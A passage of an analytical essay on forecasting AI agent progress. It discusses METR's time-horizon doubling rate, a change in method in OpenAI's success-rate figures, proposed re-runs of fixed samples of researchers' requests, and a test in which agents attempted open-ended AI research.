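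A change in method also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's September success rates included tasks on which a researcher had stepped in, while the November figures describe agents working on their own. Joining the two series would make progress look slower than it was. Because of this change, which Naam notes, the June and October figures are comparable only if both come from the newer series. Even then, four months allows barely one doubling at METR's rate, and a modest change in what researchers delegate could hide that much progress.

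The records support Naam's warning about the size of the gap much better than his claim about its growth. METR's rate is a reasonable guide to progress at OpenAI between March and October on tasks that agents complete about half the time. Progress toward doing short tasks dependably may have been much slower, so the 131-day doubling time may not hold at an 80% success rate.

### Fixed samples of real work

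OpenAI could largely settle this with records it already has. It could take a random sample of the requests that researchers made in March, restore the files to their state at the time, and run October's agents on the same requests with the same limits on time and computing power. The mix of tasks would then be identical, so any change in the success rate would come from the agents. Where the original agent had needed answers from a researcher, someone would have to supply the same answers again.

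A fixed sample of this kind would still favour work that researchers thought worth delegating in March. Open-ended research needs a separate test, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one. Its researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of credit and computing power to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

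Two rejections can't be projected forward with a growth rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The rejections are still useful evidence about a kind of work that the time horizon doesn't measure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of four major unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. Giving the same two questions to each new generation of agents would show whether the gap is closing, but only for a while, because once the original papers are public, newer models may have read the answers in training.
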